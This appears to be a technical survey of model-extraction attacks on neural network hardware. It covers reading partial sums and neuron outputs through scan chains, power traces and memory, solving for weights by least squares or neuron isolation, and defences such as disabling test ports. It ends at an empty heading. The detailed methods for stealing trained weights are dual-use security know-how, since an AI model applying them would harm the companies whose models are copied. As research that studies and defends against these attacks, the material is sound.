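# Observing intermediate neuron outputs through neural network accelerators and hardware side channels

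## Fully connected layers on accelerators and the values they produce

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights. Training sets those weights and often takes a lot of data and computing time, so a company that sells a camera or a drone with a trained network inside usually wants to keep them secret. The chip in the product never outputs the weights, but it has to calculate with them, and each calculation briefly leaves running sums and intermediate results in its circuits. What can someone who holds or tests such a chip learn about the weights from these values?

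An attacker with only software access sees little beyond the inputs and the final outputs. Potluri and Koushanfar, in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of structured survey), argue that access to the state between layers makes hardware attacks many orders of magnitude more powerful, both in the number of inputs an attacker has to try and in the accuracy of the result. This is plausible when the attacker reads the values directly, but much less clear when the attacker only measures power consumption. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated such measurements without noise and still could not recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly.

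### The arithmetic of a layer

In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. For the whole layer at once:

y = h(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b is the list of constants (the biases), and h is the nonlinear function. A neuron's pre-activation is its weighted sum plus its bias. Applying h to the pre-activation gives the neuron's output, which the next layer takes as one of its inputs. Without h, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

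Two common choices for h are ReLU (rectified linear unit), which is max(0, z) for a pre-activation z, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid gives a different output for every pre-activation, so an observer who reads the output to enough digits can calculate the pre-activation. ReLU leaves positive pre-activations unchanged but turns all negative ones into 0, so an observer can't distinguish −1 from −100.

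Fully connected layers have made up a large part of real workloads. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the TPU, a chip that Google began using in its data centres in 2015. In July 2016, networks built almost entirely from fully connected layers made up 61% of its use, against 5% for convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions of an image, whereas a fully connected layer, as Qaiss and colleagues point out, applies each weight to just one input value. Each query, meaning one input that the observer gives to the network, therefore provides only one chance to observe each weight in use.

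### One neuron in a processing element

An accelerator does this arithmetic in processing elements, small units that multiply a weight by an input and add the product to a running total. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, describe a simple design in which each element handles one neuron. An element contains a multiplier, an adder and a register (a tiny store for a single number), and the register starts at zero. In each clock cycle the element fetches one input and one weight. The multiplier forms their product, the adder adds it to the number in the register, and the register stores the new total over the old one. That total is the partial sum:

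s₀ = 0, sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + wᵢxᵢ

All elements receive the same input at once, each with its own weight. After the last input, the hardware adds the bias, applies h and writes the neuron output to a buffer for the next layer. Weights and inputs in this design are 8-bit integers, but the register is 32 bits wide because products need more bits than their factors, and adding many of them can require still more.

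A very small network makes the steps concrete. It has two inputs and two ReLU neurons. Neuron A has the weights (3, −2) and the bias 1, and neuron B has the weights (−1, 4) and the bias −3. For the input (2, 2) the two elements compute:

| Step | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Add first product | 0 + 3·2 = 6 | 0 + (−1)·2 = −2 |
| Add second product | 6 + (−2)·2 = 2 | −2 + 4·2 = 6 |
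| Add bias (pre-activation) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Apply ReLU (neuron output) | 3 | 3 |

Both neurons output 3, so someone who could read only the outputs for this one input could not tell A from B, even though they have no weight or bias in common. The partial sums distinguish them immediately. An observer who knows that the first input was 2 and reads 6 in A's register after the first step can divide 6 by 2 to get the weight, 3.

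### Where the values sit, and for how long

Each multiply-and-add requires three reads (the weight, the input and the old partial sum) and one write (the new partial sum). *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial on accelerator design, calculates that the image classifier AlexNet, with 724 million multiply-and-adds, would need nearly 3,000 million memory accesses if every read and write went to DRAM, the large memory on separate chips. Reusing values close to the arithmetic could cut that to 61 million in the best case. The main reason to do so is to save energy, since fetching a number from DRAM takes ten to a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from a register or a neighbouring processing element.

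Designers build a memory hierarchy. Registers inside the processing elements hold at most a few kilobytes, a shared on-chip buffer typically holds several hundred, and DRAM holds the rest. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) describes essentially the same layout for later accelerators. Which values stay in a processing element and which travel between elements depends on the dataflow, the designer's plan for moving data.

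The TPU, an older commercial chip, uses this arrangement. Its weights sat in 8 GiB of external DRAM, and the chip loaded them in blocks as needed. A grid of 256 by 256 multipliers sent its sums to 32-bit accumulators on the chip. An activation unit then applied ReLU or the sigmoid and put the results in a 24 MiB on-chip buffer, from which the grid read the inputs for the next layer.

The values differ greatly in how long they last. In the simple design of Brosch and colleagues, the 6 stays in neuron A's register for one clock cycle before the 2 replaces it. At the TPU's clock rate of 700 MHz, a cycle takes about 1.4 billionths of a second. A neuron output stays in the buffer at least until the next layer has used it. The weights stay in memory for as long as the model is loaded, so an attacker who could copy the memory would not need partial sums. Brosch and colleagues therefore assume that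 the device's owner cannot dump its memory, which is the case where intermediate values matter most.

The kind of chip determines how many of these values exist at the same moment. A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on one chip, with a processor core that runs a network more or less one operation at a time. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives an example with 512 KB of fast working memory for the neuron outputs and 2 MB of permanent flash memory for the weights. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simple cores that run in parallel and fetch their data from a shared memory system. Dedicated accelerators, such as the TPU or the smaller Edge TPU that Google sells for use in devices, have circuits fixed at manufacture for neural network arithmetic. In many of them, the processing elements pass values directly to one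 another.

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure after manufacture. It suits research because the same board can be configured with one processing element or sixteen. A measurement on an FPGA may therefore come from a design that researchers built for the experiment and that no product contains. Parallel accelerators dominate among current products, but Potluri and Koushanfar classified 64% of the published attacks and defences they surveyed as work on serial hardware.

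### How well an observer can see a value

An observer may get the exact value, which is 6 for neuron A after the first step. Reading a register or buffer directly gives this value with every bit correct, and the observer can then apply ordinary algebra to it.

More often the observer gets a noisy function of the value. A power or electromagnetic trace, recorded during one inference (one run of the network), rises and falls with the chip's activity, and part of that activity depends on the numbers in the registers, for instance on how many of their bits change. The 6 contributes to the measured signal along with everything else on the chip and the measuring equipment, so the observer can't read it directly from the trace. Repeating the same query and averaging the traces reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove the contributions of other neurons, which perform the same computations each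 time. Even a noise-free signal can be the same for several different numbers.

The third grade is a single bit. For a ReLU neuron, the natural choice is its activation state, which is whether it outputs zero or a positive value. With the input (2, 2), both neurons in the example are active. With (0, 1), neuron A reaches −2 + 1 = −1 and outputs 0, while B reaches 4 − 3 = 1 and stays active. The observer learns from neuron A's bit which side of its threshold the input is on, and the weights and bias determine where that threshold lies.

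The grade describes what the observer obtains, whatever the instrument. Qaiss and colleagues mention an attack by Coqueret and co-workers that uses electromagnetic measurements to determine whether individual ReLU neurons are active, so its noisy signal yields one bit per neuron. Timing can reveal even coarser information. Some hardware skips multiplications by zero, so its running time depends on the data. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe an attack that used such timing differences to predict a network's classifications. The total running time reflects how much work the chip skipped but does not by itself identify which neurons were at zero.

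### Who is in a position to look

A test facility has the closest access. Chip makers commonly include scan chains, test circuitry that links the registers so that their contents can be shifted out and checked for manufacturing faults. Potluri and Koushanfar identify outside testing companies and people who test chips already in the field as the possible attackers. They may get exact values, but this depends on who is allowed to use the test interface and whether it still works after the chip leaves the factory.

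The owner of an edge device (a product that runs the network locally, such as a smart camera) has physical access to the chip and no time limit, so they can choose inputs, attach a probe and record traces. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) also includes anyone who gets physically near the hardware, such as a hypothetical hospital employee who fits a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. A cloud provider has similar access to the computers on which its customers run their models.

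Studies differ in how much they assume this observer knows in advance, which makes their results hard to compare. Brosch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the weights, while Qaiss and colleagues assume one who knows the exact architecture. Horváth and colleagues, in their general framework, assume that the target has no countermeasures and that the attacker also owns an identical device to practise on. A second mass-market camera is easy to buy, but owning an identical device is a strong assumption when the target is a custom chip in a data centre.

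Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Cloud companies let several customers share a processor, GPU or FPGA, and one customer's program can sometimes detect effects of another's, for instance in shared caches or in delays when a GPU switches between jobs. Mohammadi and colleagues also list a remote power attack on cloud FPGAs that targeted the inputs of another customer's network. The signals available to a customer are usually coarser than those available to someone with a probe. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that power readings from a processor's own performance counters have enough resolution to extract weights, although researchers have used them to work out a network's architecture.

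### Recovering the weights or recovering the behaviour

Model recovery can be exact or functional. Exact recovery yields the stored weights. *Guess My Weight* (2026), for example, presents a method for recovering a 32-bit weight from physical measurements, correct to the last bit. Functional recovery yields a model that performs about as well as the original, regardless of its weights. Potluri and Koushanfar further distinguish between a copy that does well on the kind of data the original was made for and one that gives the same predictions as the original on any input.

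The example network shows that a copy can behave like the original without having the same weights. Doubling neuron A's weights and bias to (6, −4) and 2 doubles its output for every input. If the next layer's weights on that output are then halved, the network behaves exactly as before, apart from rounding, although several of its stored numbers are wrong. With trained networks, recovering the exact weights can also take far more traces than copying the behavior. In the noise-free simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, 5,000 traces gave a copy of the eight-layer classifier that matched the original's accuracy of about 84%, but 150,000 traces were not enough to get every weight exactly right.

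A functional copy is normally enough for a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. Potluri and Koushanfar cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. Such costs explain the interest in these attacks, though the attacks have mostly dealt with networks many thousands of times smaller than GPT-4.

An attacker can also use a copy to prepare adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. The attacker can test many changes on the copy in private, then present only the successful ones to the real device. An exact copy is the most reliable for this, because the original will misclassify the same inputs if both do the same arithmetic, but a partial copy also helps. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers that their simulated attack had recovered and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they had recovered, the more often the original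 also misclassified adversarial inputs made on the copy.

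## Computing weights from exactly known neuron outputs

The easiest network to copy is a single sigmoid neuron. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied this case on the kind of online service where a customer sends an input x and receives a probability y. That probability is the neuron's output, and the customer can calculate the pre-activation from it:

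w·x + b = ln(y / (1 − y))

The customer knows x and the number on the right side of the equation. Only the weights w and the bias b are unknown, so each query gives one linear equation, and a neuron with d inputs needs d + 1 of them. Tramèr and colleagues trained such models on public data sets and recovered them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy classified all the test inputs as the original did. The attack also worked on models that the researchers had trained themselves on Amazon's live service.

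A hidden layer, whose outputs the customer never sees, makes this much harder. The last layer's weights multiply hidden outputs that depend on other unknown weights, so the equations are no longer linear. A program has to search for a solution by repeated small corrections and may reach a wrong one. For a network with 105 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown parameters, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to get a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. If they could also have read the 20 hidden outputs, and if the hidden neurons' nonlinear function had an inverse, 106 queries could have been enough for the hidden layer, because each hidden neuron could again have been solved as a single neuron with 105 weights and a bias.

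### A separate linear system for each layer

An observer who reads the outputs of every layer, for instance through a scan chain, can treat all the layers in this way. Let y₀ be the network's input and yᵢ the outputs of layer i. If h has an inverse h⁻¹, as the sigmoid does, then

h⁻¹(yᵢ) = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

and only Wᵢ and bᵢ are unknown. Jiang, Potluri and Ho (2023), in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models*, combine N queries into one matrix equation per layer. Apart from a change of notation, it is

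P = QA

Each query fills one row of P with the layer's pre-activations and one row of Q with the previous layer's outputs, followed by a 1. A has one column for each neuron, with the weights on top and the bias at the bottom, where the 1 multiplies it. The least-squares solution is the A that makes the sum of the squared differences between P and QA as small as possible. With exact values and enough queries, the differences are all zero and there is only one solution:

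A = (QᵀQ)⁻¹QᵀP

There are enough queries for a unique solution only if the rank of Q equals its number of columns, which is the number of inputs to the layer plus one. The rank is the largest number of rows that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so repeating an old query does not increase it. All neurons in a layer share the same Q, so a layer with 2,000 neurons needs no more queries than a layer with two. A mistake in one layer does not spread to the next, because Q contains outputs that the observer has read, not outputs calculated from recovered weights.

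The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the calculation. It uses ReLU, which has no inverse, but a positive ReLU output is equal to the pre-activation. Three queries give these outputs:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | 7 |

Only the first input changes between (2, 2) and (3, 2), and it increases by 1, so the changes in the outputs equal the first weights, 3 for A and −1 for B. Comparing (2, 2) with (2, 3) in the same way gives the second weights, −2 for A and 4 for B. Subtracting the weighted inputs from the outputs at (2, 2) gives the biases, 3 − 3·2 + 2·2 = 1 for A and 3 + 1·2 − 4·2 = −3 for B.

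The third query has to be independent of the other two. If it were (4, 2) instead of (2, 3), neuron A would output 9, which the observer could already predict because raising the first input by 1 added 3. The second input would have stayed at 2 in all three queries, so its weight would still be unknown.

A silent neuron causes a different problem. For the input (1, 3), neuron A reaches 3 − 6 + 1 = −2 and outputs 0. The observer learns only that

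w₁ + 3w₂ + b ≤ 0

The queries (2, 2) and (3, 2) already gave w₁ = 3 and 2w₂ + b = −3, which reduces the inequality to w₂ ≤ 0. The true values, w₂ = −2 and b = 1, satisfy both conditions, but so do infinitely many other pairs, such as w₂ = −10 and b = 17. Neuron B outputs 8 for the same input, (1, 3), which provides the third equation for its weights and bias.

An attacker can address this by making more queries and keeping, for each neuron, only those in which its output is positive. Each neuron then has its own Q, and the equations remain linear. A neuron whose output is zero for every input can't be recovered this way, but a copy of the network can leave it out.

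### Isolating one neuron at a time

In *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, Potluri and Aysu (2021) used a more laborious method for ReLU networks. They borrowed it from electronics, where an engineer sets a circuit to an operating point, changes one voltage slightly and measures the response. In a network, the operating point is an input that makes chosen neurons active and others silent. The observer then changes one component of the input by δ. The output of an active first-layer neuron changes by δ times the neuron's weight on that component, as neuron A's did in the step from (2, 2) to (3, 2).

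For the second layer, suppose that the example network has a further neuron C, with the weights (2, −1) on the outputs of A and B and the bias 1. At the input (2, 1), A outputs 5 and B is silent, so C outputs 2·5 + 1 = 11. Raising the first input to 3 takes A to 8 and C to 17. The observer already knows that A's weight on the first input is 3, and can divide:

C's weight on A = change in C / (δ × A's weight) = 6 / (1 × 3) = 2

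The division works because A is the only active neuron in its layer. If several are active, the change in C is a sum with one unknown weight for each active neuron. Potluri and Aysu note that perturbing each input in turn does not always give enough equations. In a network with 10 inputs and 20 first-layer neurons, this gives at most 10 independent equations around one operating point for the 20 weights of each second-layer neuron.

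Finding an input that activates exactly one neuron is difficult. A random search on a computing cluster tried more than 10 billion candidates in a week, filled a terabyte of disk space and did not converge. But once the observer has recovered a layer's weights, the requirement becomes a set of linear inequalities, one per neuron, which standard software can solve. Potluri and Aysu required a pre-activation above 10 in the chosen neuron and no higher than −1 in all the others. These margins make it harder for the perturbation (they used δ = 1) to switch a neuron on or off. The perturbation only has to be small enough that no neuron changes state, because ReLU is linear on either side of zero.

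Recovering a negative weight takes an extra step. At input (1, 3), only B is active, with an output of 8, and C's pre-activation is −8 + 1 = −7. C outputs 0 before and after any small change to the input, so the observer can't determine the size of its weight on B. Potluri and Aysu therefore look for an input that strongly activates a neuron whose weight they already know to be positive and only weakly activates the neuron whose weight they want to find. In the example, (5, 3) gives A = 10, B = 4 and C = 17. Raising the second input to 4 gives A = 8, B = 8 and C = 9, so C has fallen by 8. A's output fell by 2 and its weight is 2, so A accounts for 4 of that drop. B accounts for the other 4, and its output rose by 4, so its weight is −1.

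If no input satisfies all the inequalities, the algorithm allows neurons to be active if it has already found C's weights on them, and subtracts their contributions. Once it has all the weights of a neuron, it calculates the bias. After the last neuron in a layer, it moves on to the next layer.

### How exact the recovered weights were

Potluri and Aysu tested this in a C program that simulates an accelerator's functions and is modelled on an existing simulator of Eyeriss, a research chip. They compared it with the black-box attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020), which uses only the network's inputs and final outputs. In the table, 784-32-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output. The maximum error is the largest difference between any recovered parameter and its true value.

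| Network | Queries, black-box | Queries, scan chain | Maximum error, black-box | Maximum error, scan chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 2^19.2 | 2^13.9 | 2^−30.2 | 2^−53.3 |
| 784-128-1 | 2^21.5 | 2^15.4 | 2^−29.4 | 2^−49 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 2^16 | 2^8.8 | 2^−36 | 2^−45.9 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 2^17.1 | 2^10.2 | 2^−37 | 2^−45.4 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 2^17.8 | 2^11.1 | 2^−27.1 | 2^−43.5 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 2^18.5 | 2^13 | 2^−39.7 | 2^−44.2 |

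For 784-32-1, this means about 15,300 queries instead of 600,000. An error of 2^−53.3 is roughly 9 × 10^−17. The simulation stored its values in double precision, a 64-bit floating-point format in which adjacent numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2^−53 apart, so the recovered weights were about as exact as the format allows. The errors are larger in the networks with more layers, probably because the calculation for each layer uses the recovered weights of the layers before it.

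Potluri and Aysu report that their attack is, on average, 2^20.7 times as accurate as the black-box attack, with 2^6.5 times fewer queries. The accuracy figure is misleading because it is an arithmetic mean, and one network, 784-32-1, accounts for most of it. For 80-40-20-1, the error shrank by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. The reduction in queries varies much less, from about 40-fold to 150-fold across the six networks. Both gains come largely from the additional access.

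### Random queries for all layers at once

The isolating method uses very little of the data from each query. The scan chain delivers the output of every neuron, but the observer uses two such readings to calculate a single weight. In the small network, the queries (2, 2), (3, 2) and (5, 3) leave A, B and C all active. They give three equations for each neuron, which is enough to determine all nine parameters in both layers.

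Jiang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2021 attack, built their method on this reuse. They draw random inputs, record the outputs of all layers and solve P = QA for each layer. Recovering the whole network takes only one more query than the largest number of inputs to any layer. They trained 14 networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and simulated their attack and the older one in Python. Five of the networks cover the range of the results. Accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that the original or the copy classified correctly.

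| Network | Original accuracy | Queries, isolating | Copy's accuracy, isolating | Queries, least squares | Copy's accuracy, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-512-10 | 97.84% | 824,330 | 97.84% | 785 | 97.84% |
| 784-2048-10 | 97.9% | 3,297,290 | 97.9% | 2,049 | 97.9% |
| 784-512-64-10 | 97.06% | 936,890 | 95.93% | 785 | 96.1% |
| 784-32-10-10-10 | 95.05% | 52,290 | 81.92% | 785 | 95.05% |
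| 784-256-128-64-32-10 | 97.3% | 561,354 | 11.35% | 785 | 97.3% |

With one hidden layer, both attacks produce equally good copies and differ only in the resources they need. The isolating attack breaks down in deeper networks. In the five-layer network, the constraint solver failed for an entire layer, and the copy did little better than random guessing among ten digits. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy improved by about 32 percentage points on average, but nearly all of that gain comes from five networks where the solver failed in this way. Their copy of the 784-512-64-10 network lost almost one percentage point of accuracy, although they write that their copies lose none.

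The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat. Jiang and colleagues count 51,530 queries for the isolating attack on 784-32-10, whereas Potluri and Aysu had reported about 15,300 for 784-32-1, which has only 1% fewer weights. Compared with the original figure, 785 queries is a reduction of about 20-fold, rather than the 66-fold in the newer paper. The networks also use sigmoid neurons, whereas the isolating attack relies on ReLU neurons that output exactly 0 when inactive. A sigmoid neuron's output is always above 0, so some of the solver's failures may have occurred because the method did not suit these networks. Even so, needing one query per input instead of about two per weight is a real improvement that follows directly from the algebra.

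### When the queries do not determine the weights

Random inputs almost always give Q full rank in the first layer. In deeper layers, the observer can't directly control the rows of Q, because they come from the previous layer's outputs. In the network 784-256-64-32-10, 785 random queries gave the third layer's Q a rank of only 46, although each neuron in that layer has 65 unknowns. In the five-layer network, the third layer's Q had a rank of 107 instead of the required 129, but the fourth and fifth layers had full rank again. The nonlinear function can restore variety that an earlier layer has lost.

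Jiang and colleagues attribute the missing rank to saturation. A sigmoid's output changes very little once its pre-activation is far from zero. For example, it is 0.99995 at 10 and 0.999994 at 12. They found that most neurons in the deeper layers gave outputs extremely close to 0 or 1. If a neuron's output is practically 1 for every query, its column in Q is nearly identical to the column of ones for the bias, so its weight cannot be separated from the bias. To reduce saturation, they drew the input values from a narrower range, such as 0 to 1/5 instead of 0 to 1.

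If the rank is too low, infinitely many sets of weights fit all the queries, and the attack takes the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that two inputs to a neuron are equal in every query and that the true weights on them are 5 and −1. The observer can determine only that the weights add up to 4, and the minimum-norm choice is 2 and 2. The copy is then wrong only when the two inputs differ. Jiang and colleagues explain that small weights limit the error, because an input that stayed near 0 in all the queries may be 1 on a real image, and a large wrong weight on it would then distort the result.

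In tests on all 10,000 test images, the outputs of a copied third-layer neuron mostly differed from the original's by less than 10^−9. The full 784-256-64-32-10 network kept its accuracy of 97.21% despite the missing rank. The stored weights in a layer with missing rank remain unknown, however, so this recovers only the layer's function. An observer can also accept missing rank in the first layer to save queries. With 550 queries, too few to determine the 785 unknowns of a first-layer neuron, the copies of most networks still reached about 90% accuracy.

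### Saturated and rounded outputs

Saturation also affects the other side of the equation, the pre-activations, which the observer has to calculate from the outputs. A small error in a sigmoid output y becomes an error about 1/(y(1 − y)) times as large in the pre-activation. This factor is 4 at a pre-activation of 0 and about 22,000 at 10. At 40, the output rounds to exactly 1 in double precision, so the inverse is infinite. Strongly negative pre-activations are less of a problem because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. The output for −40 is about 4 × 10^−18, which double precision stores to its usual number of significant digits.

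Both attacks assume double precision, but few products with a limited power budget would store neuron outputs that way. Qaiss and colleagues point out that 16-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. Many networks are also quantized. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes these as networks whose weights, neuron outputs or both are low-precision numbers, such as 4-bit or 8-bit integers. Potluri and Aysu leave quantized networks for later work.

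Coarse rounding can make the computed weights wrong. Suppose the chip running the example network rounds every output to the nearest multiple of 5 before storing it. Neuron A's outputs of 3, 6 and 1 become 5, 5 and 0, and the three equations give weights of 0 and −5 instead of 3 and −2. A larger change in the input reduces the error. At (12, 2), A outputs 33, which the chip stores as 35. The stored output rises from 5 to 35 when the first input rises by 10, which gives the correct weight of 3. Each stored output can be wrong by up to 2.5, so a weight estimated from an input change of 10 can be wrong by up to 0.5. Spreading the inputs further apart would reduce this maximum error.

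This has two limits. Any result above the maximum of an 8-bit output is stored as that maximum, so the observer learns only an inequality, as with a ReLU output of zero. In deeper layers, the observer also can't freely choose inputs that are far apart. But quantized weights make the task easier, because an observer who knows that a weight is a whole number can find it exactly from any estimate with an error below 0.5. Coarse outputs may therefore increase the number of queries needed without preventing exact recovery, though neither paper tested this.

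In the closest experiment, Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities that single-layer models returned. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. With two or three decimal places, the copies were worse, but still much better than those made from class labels alone. An attack on a deep network with saturated layers would probably tolerate less rounding, since the network's equations are closer to being redundant.

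Jiang and colleagues tested coarser inputs. Some systems reduce an image to a few grey levels before classifying it, to remove adversarial changes. If only black and white remain, the small random values that the attack normally uses all become 0 and the queries are useless. Drawing values from the full range between 0 and 1 avoids this, with some loss of accuracy. Smoothing the images made almost no difference.

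### What the simulations take for granted

Both scan-chain attacks assume that the observer knows the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the nonlinear function. This is probably the least troublesome assumption, because an observer who makes more queries than the minimum can check it. A wrong nonlinear function will usually produce equations that no set of weights can satisfy. Tramèr and colleagues similarly guessed undocumented features of models on Amazon's service, attempted the extraction and kept the guesses that led to a matching copy. Black-box research has also begun to extract networks without knowing their architecture, for example in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026).

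The least-squares attack's restriction to the sigmoid matters more because it excludes ReLU, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work. Keeping only the positive outputs should solve much of the problem, but the number of queries would then depend on how often each neuron is active. A neuron that is active for very few inputs could require a great many queries.

The networks were small, and the largest, 784-2048-10, has about 1.6 million weights. Size alone should not stop the least-squares attack, since a layer with 4,096 inputs needs only 4,097 independent queries however many neurons it has. The effect of depth is less certain. Five layers were enough to make the least-squares system rank-deficient, and random queries might not yield an accurate copy of a much deeper network.

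Both attacks were simulated, not run on a physical chip. In the simulations, the observer received every output of every layer, without errors and with each value already matched to its neuron.

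## Reading neuron outputs from test circuits and memory

An observer can get exact neuron outputs from a physical chip by shifting them out through its test circuitry (scan chains), or by reading them from external memory or the wires that lead to it. The published scan-chain attacks only simulated access to the test circuitry. Researchers have read the memory of a commercial accelerator system, but they were trying to recover the weights rather than neuron outputs.

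### Test mode and normal mode

A chip stores its working data in flip-flops, circuits that hold one bit each. Few flip-flops connect directly to the chip's pins, so a tester can't easily check whether the logic between them works. Pearce, Karri and Tan (2022), in *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*, explain how a scan chain solves this. Design software places a small switch in front of each flip-flop. In normal mode, the flip-flop takes its next bit from the chip's logic. In test mode, it takes the bit from its neighbour, so the flip-flops form a chain along which every bit moves one place at each clock tick. The tester feeds data in at one end and collects results at the other. Chips typically connect the chain to JTAG, a standard interface with one pin each for the clock, the mode, reset, data in and data out.

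If an 8-bit register at the end of the chain holds neuron A's output of 3 (00000011 in binary), the tester receives it in eight clock ticks.

In the attack that Potluri and Aysu describe, the chip first runs the network in normal mode on its fast system clock for a chosen number of cycles. The attacker then stops the clock, switches the chip to test mode, and uses a slower clock to shift out the register that holds the neuron output. This takes 64 ticks for a double-precision number if the register is at the end of the scan chain. The chip then returns to normal mode for the next run.

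### How the cycle count selects a neuron

The hardware computes neurons in a fixed order, so the number of fast cycles determines whose output the register holds. In Potluri and Aysu's model, a processing element adds f numbers in f − 1 cycles, and p elements share the work for one neuron. A neuron with n terms (one for each weight, plus the bias) takes

T = (f − 1) × (⌈n/(fp)⌉ + ⌈n/(f²p)⌉ + … + ⌈n/(f^M p)⌉)

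cycles, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and M is the number of rounds of addition. Each round reduces the number of terms by a factor of f. With nine terms and f = 3, a single element needs 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 cycles, one for each of the eight additions. Three elements need 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

To reach a later layer, the attacker has to let the chip compute all the layers before it. Potluri and Aysu calculate this wait by adding the time for one neuron in each layer. The total looks too low for a chip that computes neurons one after another, because a second-layer neuron needs the outputs of the whole first layer. An attacker could correct the formula, but stopping a real chip at the right moment may be harder. Potluri and Koushanfar consider it extremely difficult on an accelerator like the TPU, which is complex and runs under software, and they list it as an open problem. The cryptographic chips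 in earlier scan-chain attacks were simple and had no such software.

The single output register also affects the comparison between the two attacks in the previous section. For the network 784-32-10, the least-squares attack needs 785 queries, but it uses all 42 neuron outputs from each query. If the register holds one output at a time and every reading requires a new run, the attack would need 32,970 runs, compared with 51,530 for the isolating attack. For 784-2048-10, the least-squares attack would need about 4.2 million runs and the isolating attack 3.3 million. The least-squares attack therefore has a large advantage only on a chip that exposes many outputs at once or can resume a computation after a scan.

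### Is the test facility a realistic attacker?

The attacker in both scan-chain papers is an outsourced test facility. It runs system-level tests, in which the chip does its normal work, so it can choose inputs and switch modes. The attacker also has to know which position in the chain belongs to which register, and Potluri and Aysu expect it to learn this by reverse engineering the chip.

The weakest assumption is that the chip already contains the secret network during manufacturing tests. A manufacturer can test for faults using arbitrary weights, and the testing facility can't steal a trained network that the company loads afterward. An attack during tests of deployed devices is more plausible because those chips hold the real weights. Potluri and Koushanfar report that most semiconductor companies are considering scan tests in the field to find hardware errors that silently corrupt data.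 These tests require a test port that still works after the chip is sold.

The attack is also useful only if the chain reaches the neuron outputs but not the weights. Jiang and colleagues assume the weights are in private storage outside the chain. This is reasonable for weights in a memory array, because a scan chain links flip-flops, not memory cells. But each weight also has to reach a multiplier, often through an adjacent register. If the chain included that register, the attacker could read the weights one by one without solving any equations.

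Potluri and Aysu chose the output register because its contents are predictable. After a given number of cycles, it holds a particular neuron's output, just before the chip sends that output to DRAM. They rule out partial sums because, they say, the registers that configure the accelerator are tamper-proof. Cryptographic chips have the same weakness when a scan chain exposes intermediate results. Pearce and colleagues attack a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, and find the key even though it is not in the chain.

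### Closing the test port

The simplest protection is to leave the test connections inside the package, without pins. Anyone who opens the package can still reach them, as can a facility that tests chips before packaging. Manufacturers can also disable the test port with fuses or protection bits, or require a password to use it. Permanently disabling the port prevents later scan tests, while a password still allows them, but the manufacturer must manage the passwords and give them to testers. Pearce and colleagues warn that an attacker with physical access and enough time can still defeat such protections.

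Other defences leave the port open but keep secret data out of it. Potluri and Aysu mention mode reset, which clears the registers whenever the chip changes modes. This fits the problem well because their attack depends on carrying a neuron output from normal mode into test mode. However, it also prevents engineers from pausing a running chip to examine its state while debugging. Nor does mode reset stop attacks that stay in test mode, which researchers have already found for cryptographic chips.

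Secure Scan, another design for cryptographic chips, gives the tester a dummy key and keeps the real one out of test mode. The equivalent for a neural network would be a set of dummy weights. Designers have also tried scrambling the order of the chain. Some of these designs reduce the share of manufacturing faults that a test can detect, others need extra wiring, and researchers broke at least one after it was published.

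All these defences come from cryptography, and Potluri and Koushanfar found no work that had tested them on neural network hardware. They attribute this partly to a lack of equipment. Several companies sell boards for practising power attacks, but academic researchers had no comparable platform for scan chains.

### When neuron outputs leave the chip

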